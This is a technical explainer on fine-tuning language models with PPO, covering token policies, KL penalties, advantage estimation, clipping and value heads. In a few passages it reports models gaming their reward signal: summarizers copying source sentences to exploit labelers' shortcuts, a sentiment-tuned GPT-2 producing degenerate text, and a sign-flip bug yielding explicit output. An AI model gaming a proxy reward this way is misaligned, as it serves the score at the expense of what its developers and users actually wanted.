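# Fine-tuning a language model with PPO and a value head, and what the training changes in the model

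## How a language model's probabilities become a policy

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, called a token. Developers pretrain it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions, solve mathematics problems or operate software. Reinforcement learning is one method for this later stage. The model writes something, a scoring procedure gives the result a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make highly rewarded text more probable. Much of the early work of this kind used proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO relies on a second output, the value head, which predicts the reward still to come.

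Reinforcement learning developed around game players and robots, so its concepts of states, actions and policies have to be mapped onto text. Most of this mapping is straightforward, but the developer has to make a few choices, and these affect what the training does.

### From logits to a distribution over tokens

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained with PPO, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. For each token v in the vocabulary the network's last layer produces a number z_v, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

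π(v | s) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here s is the text so far. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To generate text, a program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the probability of its first token given the prompt, times that of its second token given the prompt and the first, and so on.

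### Text generation as a decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. A language model is already a policy, because its softmax output gives a probability to each possible next token. The next token is the action, and the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy for training.

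In plain text generation, the next state is the old state with the new token added at the end, so the transition is deterministic and all the randomness in a rollout comes from sampling the tokens. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac et al., 2023) contrasts this with its own setting, a text game in which the model issues a command and the game determines the next description by rules the model isn't given.

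The reward usually comes only at the end, because a half-written proof or summary has no score. Every token but the last then earns zero, and the return, the sum of rewards from a given point to the end, is the same from any point in the reply. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that virtually all work on human feedback sets γ to 1, since the score belongs to the reply as a whole and there is no principled reason to count some positions for less. It is hard to work out which tokens deserve the credit, especially in long replies. The continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks were 24 tokens long, but Lambert puts answers to hard reasoning problems at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, and a single number at the end of such a text carries little information about any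 one token.

Rewards come from three sources, the first of which is human preference. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of a text and asked which was best. They trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the choice, and used its score as the reward. They used 5,000 comparisons for stylistic tasks and 60,000 for summarization. This method can reward qualities that nobody can write a formula for, but it optimizes a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself. The summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that this exploited the labelers' quick rules of thumb.

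Where an automatic check is possible, it uses fewer resources and is harder to exploit. A program can compare the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run tests on code the model generates. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The third source of reward is an environment that responds to what the model does. In *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed a model in a simulated kitchen. It received a reward of 0.2 for chopping a correct ingredient and 1 for delivering the right dish, with deductions of 0.1 for a wrong delivery and 0.001 for every time step. The model could therefore receive some reward before it delivered a dish. Large training runs mix the sources. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage that combines rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks,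 some of which use real search and coding tools, with a reward model that uses a separate rubric for each general prompt.

### The vocabulary of the training stage

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given example outputs, token by token. It needs somebody to supply the examples. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, need only a score, because the examples are the model's own rollouts. In Lambert's notation the change to the weights is proportional to

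Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

where the gradient term is the direction that makes action a more probable and Ψ is a number for how good the action was. The step resembles a step of SFT on the model's own text, with a weight that can be negative. In PPO the weight is the advantage: how much better the action turned out than the value, meaning the return expected from that state under the current policy.

The formula assumes on-policy training, in which the rollouts come from the current model or a very recent version of it. The model that generates the rollouts is rarely identical to the one being updated. Large systems generate text on one set of processors and update weights on another, so some rollouts come from slightly older weights.

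Reward alone can pull a model a long way from ordinary language. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent text if they optimized a sentiment score without restraint. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and subtracted a penalty for drifting from it:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, r the reward model's score, π the policy, ρ the reference model, and β a constant that sets the strength. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to ρ, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q it is

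KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

and it is zero only when the two are identical. Its two directions give different numbers. If p is the three-token distribution above and q assigns 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, then KL(p ‖ q) is 0.160 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.116, in the natural-log units called nats. The larger figure comes from the third token, which is fairly likely under p and almost absent under q. A figure for drift means little without its direction. Nor is the penalty universal: Lambert observes that many projects on verifiable rewards switch it off, and the DeepSeek developers found that mathematics could gain from a weak penalty or none.

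The entropy of a single distribution, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), measures how spread out it is. The distribution p has an entropy of 0.83 nats and the sharper q has 0.44. Three equally likely tokens would have 1.10, and a distribution with all its probability on one token would have zero. If training drives entropy towards zero, the model produces nearly the same text every time and no longer tries alternatives that might have earned a higher reward.

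Much of the recent evidence on reinforcement learning for language models comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's general form but has no value head or other critic (a network that predicts values). GRPO samples a group of replies to the same prompt and computes each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward. The original version also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. Omitting the critic avoids storing and training a second large network, but GRPO requires many samples per prompt.

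### Before and after 2019

Researchers applied policy gradients to text generation well before they had large pretrained models. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato and colleagues (2015) pointed out that a network trained only to continue human-written text must later continue its own text, including its errors. They trained the network on its own output with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The reward was BLEU or ROUGE-2, automatic scores of overlap with a reference translation or summary. Bahdanau and colleagues soon added a critic, an early relative of the value head, that predicted the value of each token, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). For summarization, Paulus and colleagues (2017) used no critic in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They compared the reward of a sampled summary with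 that of the summary the model produces when it always takes the most probable token. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that human readers gave their model an average readability score of 4.18 after training on the reward alone, 6.76 after supervised training alone and 7.04 after a mixture of the two. The overlap score was evidently a poor measure of good prose. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues instead started from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, already fluent from pretraining, and based the reward on human choices. In the style tasks, human judges preferred the tuned model's output to the untuned model's at least 86% of the time.

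### One token, one reply or one command

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes a coarser view than treating each token as an action. The prompt is the state, the complete reply is a single action, and the episode ends there. This one-step problem is known as a bandit problem. GRPO computes its advantages for whole replies, while PPO with a value head computes them token by token.

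The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If all the tokens share one advantage, the basic policy-gradient update is therefore the same whether we treat the whole reply or each token as an action. The updates differ when the advantage varies from token to token, which a value head makes possible.

Games, household simulators and similar environments accept only certain commands, so the natural choice of action is one command from a list. Carta and colleagues used a grid world with six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. They considered several ways to get a probability for each command.

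The simplest way to get an action from a language model is to let it write freely and look for a command in the text. This takes a single generation and lets the model reason first, but the output may not match any action on the list of legal moves, and the developer then has to improvise a rule for mapping it to one. Tan and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for a tomato and lettuce salad and keeps naming cucumber and pepper, which are not in the kitchen. Instructions to stay within the list helped only partly, especially with smaller models.

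Another option is to attach a new output layer that produces one number per command. One pass through the network then gives the whole distribution, and every move is legal. But the new layer starts from random weights, so the preferences the model acquired in pretraining, such as chopping a tomato before serving it, do not directly shape its first moves. The layer also covers a fixed list of commands, so adding one requires a new output and more training.

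Carta and colleagues scored the commands as text. The program appends each command to the prompt and multiplies the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives a policy over the list. (Many descriptions call this a softmax over summed log-probabilities.) Every move is legal, the pretrained output layer is still used, and the list can change from one step to the next. However, the method takes a lot of computation because the network has to process every command at every step. Carta and colleagues divided the work among parallel copies of the model. Tan and colleagues, who scored commands in the same way, conceded that training a small conventional agent from scratch took far less time and computation.

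### Why raw products favour short commands

Suppose the list has three commands. The two tokens of "go forward" have probabilities 0.3 and 0.9, the two tokens of "turn left" have probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, and the single token "drop" has probability 0.1.

| Command | Product | Share of the sum | Product to the power 1/length | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go forward | 0.27 | 0.474 | 0.520 | 0.487 |
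| turn left | 0.20 | 0.351 | 0.447 | 0.419 |
| drop | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.094 |

The products add up to only 0.57, because the model gives the other 0.43 to texts that begin in some other way. Dividing by the sum discards those texts but doesn't correct for length. Every token probability is below one, so each additional token makes the product smaller, and "drop" has one token while the other commands have two. In the raw policy "drop" has half the probability of "turn left", although its one token is less than a quarter as probable as a typical token of "turn left" (0.10 against 0.447, the geometric mean of 0.4 and 0.5). A command of three tokens, each with probability 0.4, would have a probability of 0.064, which is lower than that of "drop" even though each of its tokens is four times as probable.

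Raising each product to the power 1/length gives the geometric mean of the command's token probabilities, so commands are compared by their typical token probability. This lowers the share of "drop" from 0.175 to 0.094. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) used this formula for its agents, following Tan and colleagues.

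Normalizing a command's probability by its length in tokens slightly distorts the score. Tan and colleagues noticed that when a word spans several tokens, the first carries nearly all the uncertainty. Their model split "chop" into "ch", with a probability between 0 and 20%, and "op", which then followed with a probability of 90 to 99%. If the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.95, their product is 0.095, and its square root is 0.31. "Chop" then scores about three times as high as a one-token word with a probability of 0.10, only because the tokenizer split it. Tan and colleagues therefore preferred to take the root by the number of words, which leaves "chop" at 0.095. They also found training without any normalization prone to sudden collapses. With either normalization, the wording of the listed commands still affects the initial policy. "Pick up tomato" scores far below "pick up the tomato"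 because the model assigns a low probability to the missing article, and nouns that the prompt repeats become more probable.

### Temperature, truncation and matching probabilities

Programs that generate text usually adjust the softmax output before sampling from it. One common adjustment is temperature, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5 the distribution 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 becomes 0.867, 0.117, 0.016; at T = 2 it flattens to 0.506, 0.307, 0.186. Another adjustment, truncation, removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) gives the standard definitions, in which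 the kept tokens' probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In the example, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 both keep the first two tokens, at 0.731 and 0.269, and set the third to zero.

Each sampling adjustment creates a different policy from the one the softmax describes. This is harmless if the goal is only to generate good text, but it matters in training because the policy gradient is correct only if the learner computes the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under the same distribution the sampler used.

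When tokens come from π, the average of ∇ log π over them is zero, so adding a constant to every advantage changes nothing on average, because the upward pushes on frequent and rare tokens cancel exactly. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) show in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that when the tokens come from another distribution μ, a constant advantage c moves the logits, on average, in proportion to c(μ − π). In the truncated example, c(μ − π) is +0.066c, +0.024c and −0.090c for the three tokens. If c is positive, the policy sharpens towards the sampler. If c is negative, the third token gains probability even though the sampler never drew it and it never received a reward. This puts more probability outside the truncated set, which widens the mismatch and speeds up the drift.

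A mismatch between truncated sampling and the learner's full softmax can also harm GRPO-style training, even though the advantages in a group sum to zero. They sum to zero when each reply counts once, but a loss that counts every token equally gives long replies more weight. Long replies fail more often, so the weighted sum tends to be negative. In an experiment with group averages and no critic, Wang and colleagues trained a model of 2 billion parameters on mathematics. They sampled with top-k of 20 and top-p of 0.95 while the learner used the full softmax, and they counted replies that ran over the length limit as failures. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25 and to zero by step 50. When they rescaled the learner's probabilities over the same truncated set, accuracy was 69.2% after 100 steps. A model of 9 billion parameters, which had already had 20 steps of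 uncorrected training, dropped from 78.7% to 75.3% in ten further steps without the correction and rose to 84.2% with it. Part of that rise may be recovery from the earlier damage, but exact sampling reached 84.0% from the same starting point, which suggests that the mismatch caused the harm, rather than truncation itself.

Developers can make sampling and learning use the same distribution in several ways. Ziegler and colleagues built a temperature below 1 into the model by dividing its logits by that temperature once at the start, so that both sampling and learning could then run at temperature 1. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of their code, reports an informal test in which omitting this division in the learner made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and hurt performance. The DeepSeek developers truncate the distribution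 to keep extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets. They store the list of tokens that remain at each position and apply it again in the learner, a technique they call Keep Sampling Mask. *Stale but Stable* (2026) takes the simpler approach of sampling at temperature 1 without truncation.

Reweighting, the usual correction for samples from the wrong distribution, is a weaker remedy. It multiplies each sample by its importance ratio, π/μ. This works for temperature, because every token still has some chance of appearing. For truncation, the ratio is the same for all surviving tokens (0.91 in the example), so reweighting shrinks the drift slightly without changing its direction. Wang and colleagues found that 98% of the effect remained. Of 55 frameworks, reports and recipes that disclosed their training sampler, they counted 7 that used a mismatched sampler with no correction.

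Even with the same temperature and no truncation, the sampler and the learner assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Lambert explains that this happens with identical weights because the software for fast generation and the software for training use different numerical precision and low-level routines. The gap is small early in training and widens as the policy sharpens, according to measurements in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A small average gap can hide large gaps on a few tokens. In the reinforcement learning of *LongCat-Next* (2026), a model that handles images and sound as well as text, the developers often traced a collapse to one or a few tokens in a sequence. These tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as low as 0.01 in the learner, while the other tokens differed by about 0.001. Capping the importance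 ratios delayed the collapse by a few steps, and strict filtering of the training data kept the noisy samples out.

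## The PPO update, token by token

PPO adjusts a model's weights to raise the average reward of its replies. The scoring procedure doesn't depend on those weights, so they affect the average only by changing how probable each reply is. The calculation therefore starts with how the average changes when those probabilities change.

### From average reward to a gradient

For a prompt x, the expected reward is

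J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y)

where the sum covers every possible reply y. Nobody can compute it directly: GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹¹³ replies of 24 tokens. Lambert sets out the standard way round this. The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so ∇π = π ∇ log π, and

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from the policy, so a program can estimate it by sampling replies, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the products. Because the calculation never differentiates the reward, the reward can come from a person's choice or a pass-or-fail test.

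Since the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the gradient splits up by token:

∇J = E[ Σ_t R ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

In a game or a simulated kitchen, the probability of an episode also depends on how the environment responds. The terms for those responses don't contain the model's weights, so their gradient is zero. The token at position t can't affect earlier rewards, so we can replace R with G_t, the return from position t onwards.

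### What one sampled token does to the logits

The log-probability of token a is z_a − log Σ_u exp(z_u). The derivative of the first term with respect to a logit z_v is 1 if v is the chosen token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second is the softmax probability π(v | s), as the short proof in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows. Subtracting gives

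∂ log π(a | s) / ∂z_v = 1 − π(a | s) if v = a, and −π(v | s) for every other token

A policy-gradient step multiplies this gradient by the advantage A and a learning rate η. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives the resulting change in each logit. The formula treats each state's logits as independent of those in other states. A real update changes weights that all states share, so it also shifts probabilities in other states.

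Take the earlier distribution of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and suppose the model samples the second token and its advantage is 1. With η = 0.1, its logit rises by 0.076 and the other two fall by 0.067 and 0.009. Rewarding one token thus lowers the logit of every other token and their combined probability, but not always each individual probability. Here the first token's probability falls to 0.638 and the second's rises to 0.271, but the third's also rises slightly, from 0.0900 to 0.0915, because the first token's logit fell much more than the third's.

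A negative advantage reverses the signs. The penalized token's logit falls, and the other logits rise in proportion to their tokens' current probabilities, so tokens that were already likely gain the most. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this pattern as a soft redistribution towards the other candidates. With an advantage of −1 in the same example, the first token's probability rises to 0.691 and the third's falls to 0.0883.

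The size of the push also depends on how probable the sampled token was. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01 on its own logit, while one with a probability of 0.05 gets 0.95. The logits of rare tokens still change slowly, because the model seldom samples them. On each visit to a state, a token's logit changes on average by η times the token's probability times its advantage, so a good token with a probability of 0.001 gains only a thousandth of η times its advantage. If the model never samples a token, no reward reinforces it directly, though it can still become more probable through the shared weights or when other tokens lose probability. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limitation, because its examples can contain tokens that the model would almost never sample.

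### Why subtracting a baseline helps

Raw returns make poor weights. If every reply scores between 10 and 11, the formula pushes up every token the model samples, good or bad, and the good ones win only because their pushes are slightly larger. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s), a number that may depend on the state but not on the token chosen there. The average effect of the subtracted part is

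Σ_v π(v | s) b(s) ∇ log π(v | s) = b(s) Σ_v ∇π(v | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The expected gradient is therefore the same with any baseline.

A baseline can reduce the variance of the updates without changing their average. Suppose a state allows two tokens, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5, and that A leads to a return of 11 and B to 10. Without a baseline, sampling A raises its logit by 5.5 (in units of η) and sampling B lowers A's logit by 5. The average change is +0.25, which is in the right direction, but each individual update is at least twenty times that size, and half of them go the wrong way. With a baseline of 10.5, the weights become 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so sampling either token raises A's logit by exactly 0.25, and the variance is zero.

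A badly chosen baseline can increase the variance. The natural choice is the value, which turns the weight into the advantage. This gives almost the lowest variance possible, according to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015). GRPO's baseline, the group average, includes the reply's own reward, so it isn't quite independent of the action. The algebra in Lambert's textbook shows that the only effect is to multiply each advantage by a constant, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

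### Generalized advantage estimation

Nobody knows the true advantages, so PPO estimates them from the numbers that the value head predicts at each position. The building block is the one-step error:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The temporal-difference error δ_t compares the value head's prediction before a token with the reward for that token plus the prediction after it. If the predictions are exact, δ_t is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. Otherwise, the value head's errors carry over into the policy update. Another option is to subtract V(s_t) from the actual return. This keeps the policy gradient unbiased even when the value head is inaccurate, because V(s_t) serves only as a baseline, but the estimate includes the randomness of every later token.

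Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two. It averages estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step. The sum simplifies to

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0 only the one-step error remains. At λ = 1 all the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(s_t).

Take a reply of three tokens that earns a reward of 1 at the end. The value head predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.6 before the third. With γ = 1:

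| Token | Predicted value | One-step error | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.566 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first advantage at λ = 0.95 is 0.3 + 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.9025 × 0.4 = 0.566. The choice of λ changes the sign of the second token's advantage. At λ = 0, PPO uses only the one-step error and makes the token less likely, because the predicted chance of success fell from 0.7 to 0.6 after it. At λ = 0.95 or 1, the eventual success outweighs that drop, and PPO makes the token more likely. Which update is right depends on whether the drop reflected a real mistake or noise in the critic.

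Both γ and λ reduce variance by giving distant events less weight. A γ below 1 changes the goal by undervaluing late rewards, so it biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, whereas a λ below 1 adds bias only where the critic is wrong. In experiments with simulated walking robots, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, and they suggested this difference in bias as the likely reason. Language models are usually trained with γ at 1, which leaves only λ to choose.

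### The ratio and the clip

Sampling text is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. PPO corrects for this with an importance ratio, here the token's new probability divided by its old one:

w_t = π(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

The objective for each token becomes w_t A_t instead of A_t log π(a_t | s_t). At the start of a batch, every ratio w_t is 1 and the two objectives have the same gradient. The ratio becomes a less reliable correction with each further gradient step on the batch, because it accounts for the change in the token's probability but not for the change in the probability of reaching that state. Maximizing w_t A_t without a limit would also push the ratio as far from 1 as the optimizer could move it.

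Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore introduced the clipped objective:

L_t = min( w_t A_t, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With their suggested ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it, and that two gradient steps have taken it to 0.26. The ratio is 1.3, so the objective is 1.2 × A_t. That is a constant, its gradient is zero, and the token stops contributing to the update. The minimum in the formula makes the clip one-sided:

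| Advantage | Probability, from 0.20 to | Ratio | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.26 | 1.3 | None |
| Positive | 0.15 | 0.75 | Raises the token |
| Negative | 0.26 | 1.3 | Lowers the token |
| Negative | 0.15 | 0.75 | None |

In the second and third rows, the token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, perhaps because of updates to other tokens, and PPO keeps the gradient that moves it back.

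The clip removes the incentive to move a token's ratio beyond the clip range, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside it. One large step can overshoot, and updates for other tokens can keep moving the ratio after the token's own gradient has reached zero, because all tokens share the same weights. Hugging Face's reproduction of the 2019 code compared two versions of Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by its recent gradients. With TensorFlow's version, which the original used, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.23 after two epochs of training, and about 0.5% of them were clipped. PyTorch's version handles one small constant differently and takes bigger steps early on. With the same clip range, its ratios ran from 0.40 to 1.81.

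The first evidence that clipping works came from simulated robotics. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues ran each objective three times on each of seven tasks and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy averaged 0.74 at best. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and started from random weights, so the ranking may not carry over to large pretrained models.

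### The per-token KL penalty

PPO for language models usually adds the penalty for drifting from the reference model ρ. The earlier formula subtracted it once per reply, but the program can also charge each token for its own share:

r_t = −β log [π(a_t | s_t) / ρ(a_t | s_t)], plus the reply's score at the last token

In the three-token example, suppose β is 0.05 and the first token has a probability of 0.20 under the policy and 0.10 under the reference model. The penalty reduces its reward by 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035. If the two models give the other tokens equal probabilities and the predicted values stay the same, the first one-step error falls from 0.3 to 0.265 and the advantage at λ = 0.95 falls from 0.566 to 0.531. The update still raises the token's probability, but by a little less. A token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference model gets a small bonus. The value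 head learns to predict returns after these adjustments, so over time the predicted values include part of the penalty.

Unlike the score, the penalty depends on the weights. But the gradient needs no extra term for this dependence, because that term would be a constant times the average of ∇ log π, which is zero.

The clip and the KL penalty both hold the policy back, but they compare it with different models. The clip compares the policy with the version that wrote the current batch, so it limits only the change made on that batch. A token's probability could rise by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten successive batches, from 0.01 to 0.062, without a single clipped gradient. The KL penalty compares the policy with a copy that never changes, so it limits total drift. After those ten batches, with β = 0.05, the penalty would be 0.091 each time the policy used the token, and it would continue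 for as long as the two probabilities differed. The theory section covers how these two limits affect the final policy.

Ziegler and colleagues published samples that show what happens without the KL penalty. They trained a small GPT-2 to maximize a sentiment classifier's score, and its continuations became strings such as "easily easily easily!" An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its probabilities, didn't restore normal language. The penalty preserves the language, but the reward still determines the content, as a bug in another run showed. The bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty in a way that still kept the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text.

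### One iteration of the 2019 recipe

Ziegler and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 2 million episodes, each with one prompt and one reply. For the style tasks, they had first fine-tuned the model on a collection of books.

1. The program draws 1,024 book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, and the policy continues each by 24 tokens. (Summarization used batches of 512.) The program stores the probability of every sampled token, which becomes π_old, and the value head's predictions.

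2. The reward model scores each continuation. Its developers had rescaled it so that the untrained policy's outputs averaged 0 with a variance of 1. A continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24 gets a fixed −1 instead.

3. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. The program subtracts the KL penalty at each token and adds the score at the last one. In the very first iteration the policy and the reference model are identical, so every penalty is zero.

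4. The program computes the advantages with γ = 1. Hugging Face found that the code also rescales the numbers at this stage, a step the original paper leaves out. It divides the rewards by their standard deviation, then shifts and scales the advantages to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

5. The optimizer makes four passes over the batch, with one gradient step per pass. Every ratio is 1 at the first step, so clipping can only begin at the second. The same steps train the value head. The learning rate starts at 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ for style tasks and half that for summarization, and declines to zero over the run.

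6. The program adjusts β, discards the batch and starts again with the updated policy.

At 1,024 episodes per batch, the whole run comes to about 1,950 iterations and 7,800 gradient steps.

The rescaling in the fourth step subtracts the batch average, which can change the sign of an advantage. If the three-token reply were the entire batch, its advantages of 0.566, 0.28 and 0.4 would become 1.29, −1.15 and −0.13, and PPO would discourage the last two tokens even though the reply was successful. A real batch holds some 24,600 tokens from good and bad continuations, so its average is usually close to zero and few signs change.

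Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. They chose a target for the KL divergence and applied this rule after each batch:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e)

If the divergence is 9 nats and the target is 6, the relative error of 0.5 is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2%, from 0.15 to 0.153 for example. At that pace β doubles in 35 batches. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. Six nats over 24 tokens is a quarter of a nat per token, so a typical sampled token was about 1.28 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The formula in the original paper measures divergence from the reference model, although Hugging Face describes it as distance from the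 previous policy. For summarization, the researchers kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

Hugging Face closely matched the original learning curves on the style tasks. On summarization, the reward rose, but training was brittle and the team struggled to reproduce the sentence-copying behaviour that Ziegler and colleagues had reported.

### What recent reasoning runs changed

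Training on problems with checkable answers has kept the general shape of this procedure but changed many of its settings. The most visible change is the removal of the KL penalty. Lambert gives no reason, but the 2019 paper suggests one. The penalty was partly meant to keep the policy among texts that the reward model could judge reliably, and a program that compares a final answer with the correct one doesn't become less reliable when the style of the reasoning changes. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

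Another change is asymmetric clipping. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses limits of 0.8 and 1.28 instead of the symmetric 0.8 and 1.2. The 1.2 limit never affects a token that starts above a probability of 0.83, since its ratio can't reach 1.2, but a token at 0.01 loses its gradient once it reaches 0.012. The symmetric clip therefore holds back the rare tokens that might begin a better line of reasoning, and Lambert says a higher upper limit encourages exploration. The change is small, since the token at 0.01 can now reach only 0.0128. CISPO, another method without a critic, goes further. It caps the ratio but uses it only as a weight on the ordinary policy gradient, so no token loses its gradient entirely.

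Runs that still use PPO with a critic have also changed λ. *Start Classifying* (2026), which trained models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, set both γ and λ to 1 and clipped asymmetrically. It reports choosing λ = 1 because that value worked best for the policy. The arithmetic for long replies also favors λ = 1. The final reward enters only through the last one-step error, which reaches the first token with a weight of λ raised to the number of tokens in between. With λ = 0.95, which Lambert gives as a common default, that weight is 0.31 for a continuation of 24 tokens, 0.006 for about 100 and less than 10⁻²² for 1,000. The training signal for early tokens in a long solution would then come almost entirely from the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. Setting λ to 1 gives the final reward full weight at every token but increases variance.

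The method of averaging over the batch also matters for longer replies, though it barely mattered when every continuation had 24 tokens. If the program averages within each reply first, every reply counts equally, so a token in a short reply has more influence than a token in a long one. In Lambert's example, replies of 4 and 7 tokens have gradients of 0.25 and 0.14 per token. DAPO and *Start Classifying* instead average over all tokens at once, which gives long replies more weight.

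Projects differ most in how many gradient steps they take per batch. DAPO takes 16. Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models trained with PPO, made four passes per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable. Many projects take a single step. In that case, if the sampler and the learner compute the same probabilities, every ratio is exactly 1 when the program computes the gradient, so the clip has no effect. Of the two restraints, only the KL penalty still limits the policy's drift. If the developers have removed that too, the drift depends mainly on the learning rate and the length of training.

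## How the value head is attached and trained

PPO uses predicted values to compute advantages. These values come from an output layer that is tiny compared with the rest of the model. A developer mainly has to decide which network to put under that layer and which weights to start from.

### One number at each position

A language model computes a vector at every token position, called the hidden state, and its last layer turns that vector into logits. The value head is another output layer, which turns the hidden state h_t into a single number:

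V(s_t) = w · h_t + b

With a hidden size of 4,096, the head has 4,097 parameters, 4,096 in w and one in b. At the same width, an output layer for GPT-2's vocabulary would need about 206 million. Some projects use a small multilayer network instead of the linear map. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units would have 4.2 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number in a 7-billion-parameter model. It isn't clear that the extra layers help. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of head to a model's hidden states to predict its average reward on each prompt. The linear head's predictions correlated with the true averages at least as well as the multilayer network's.

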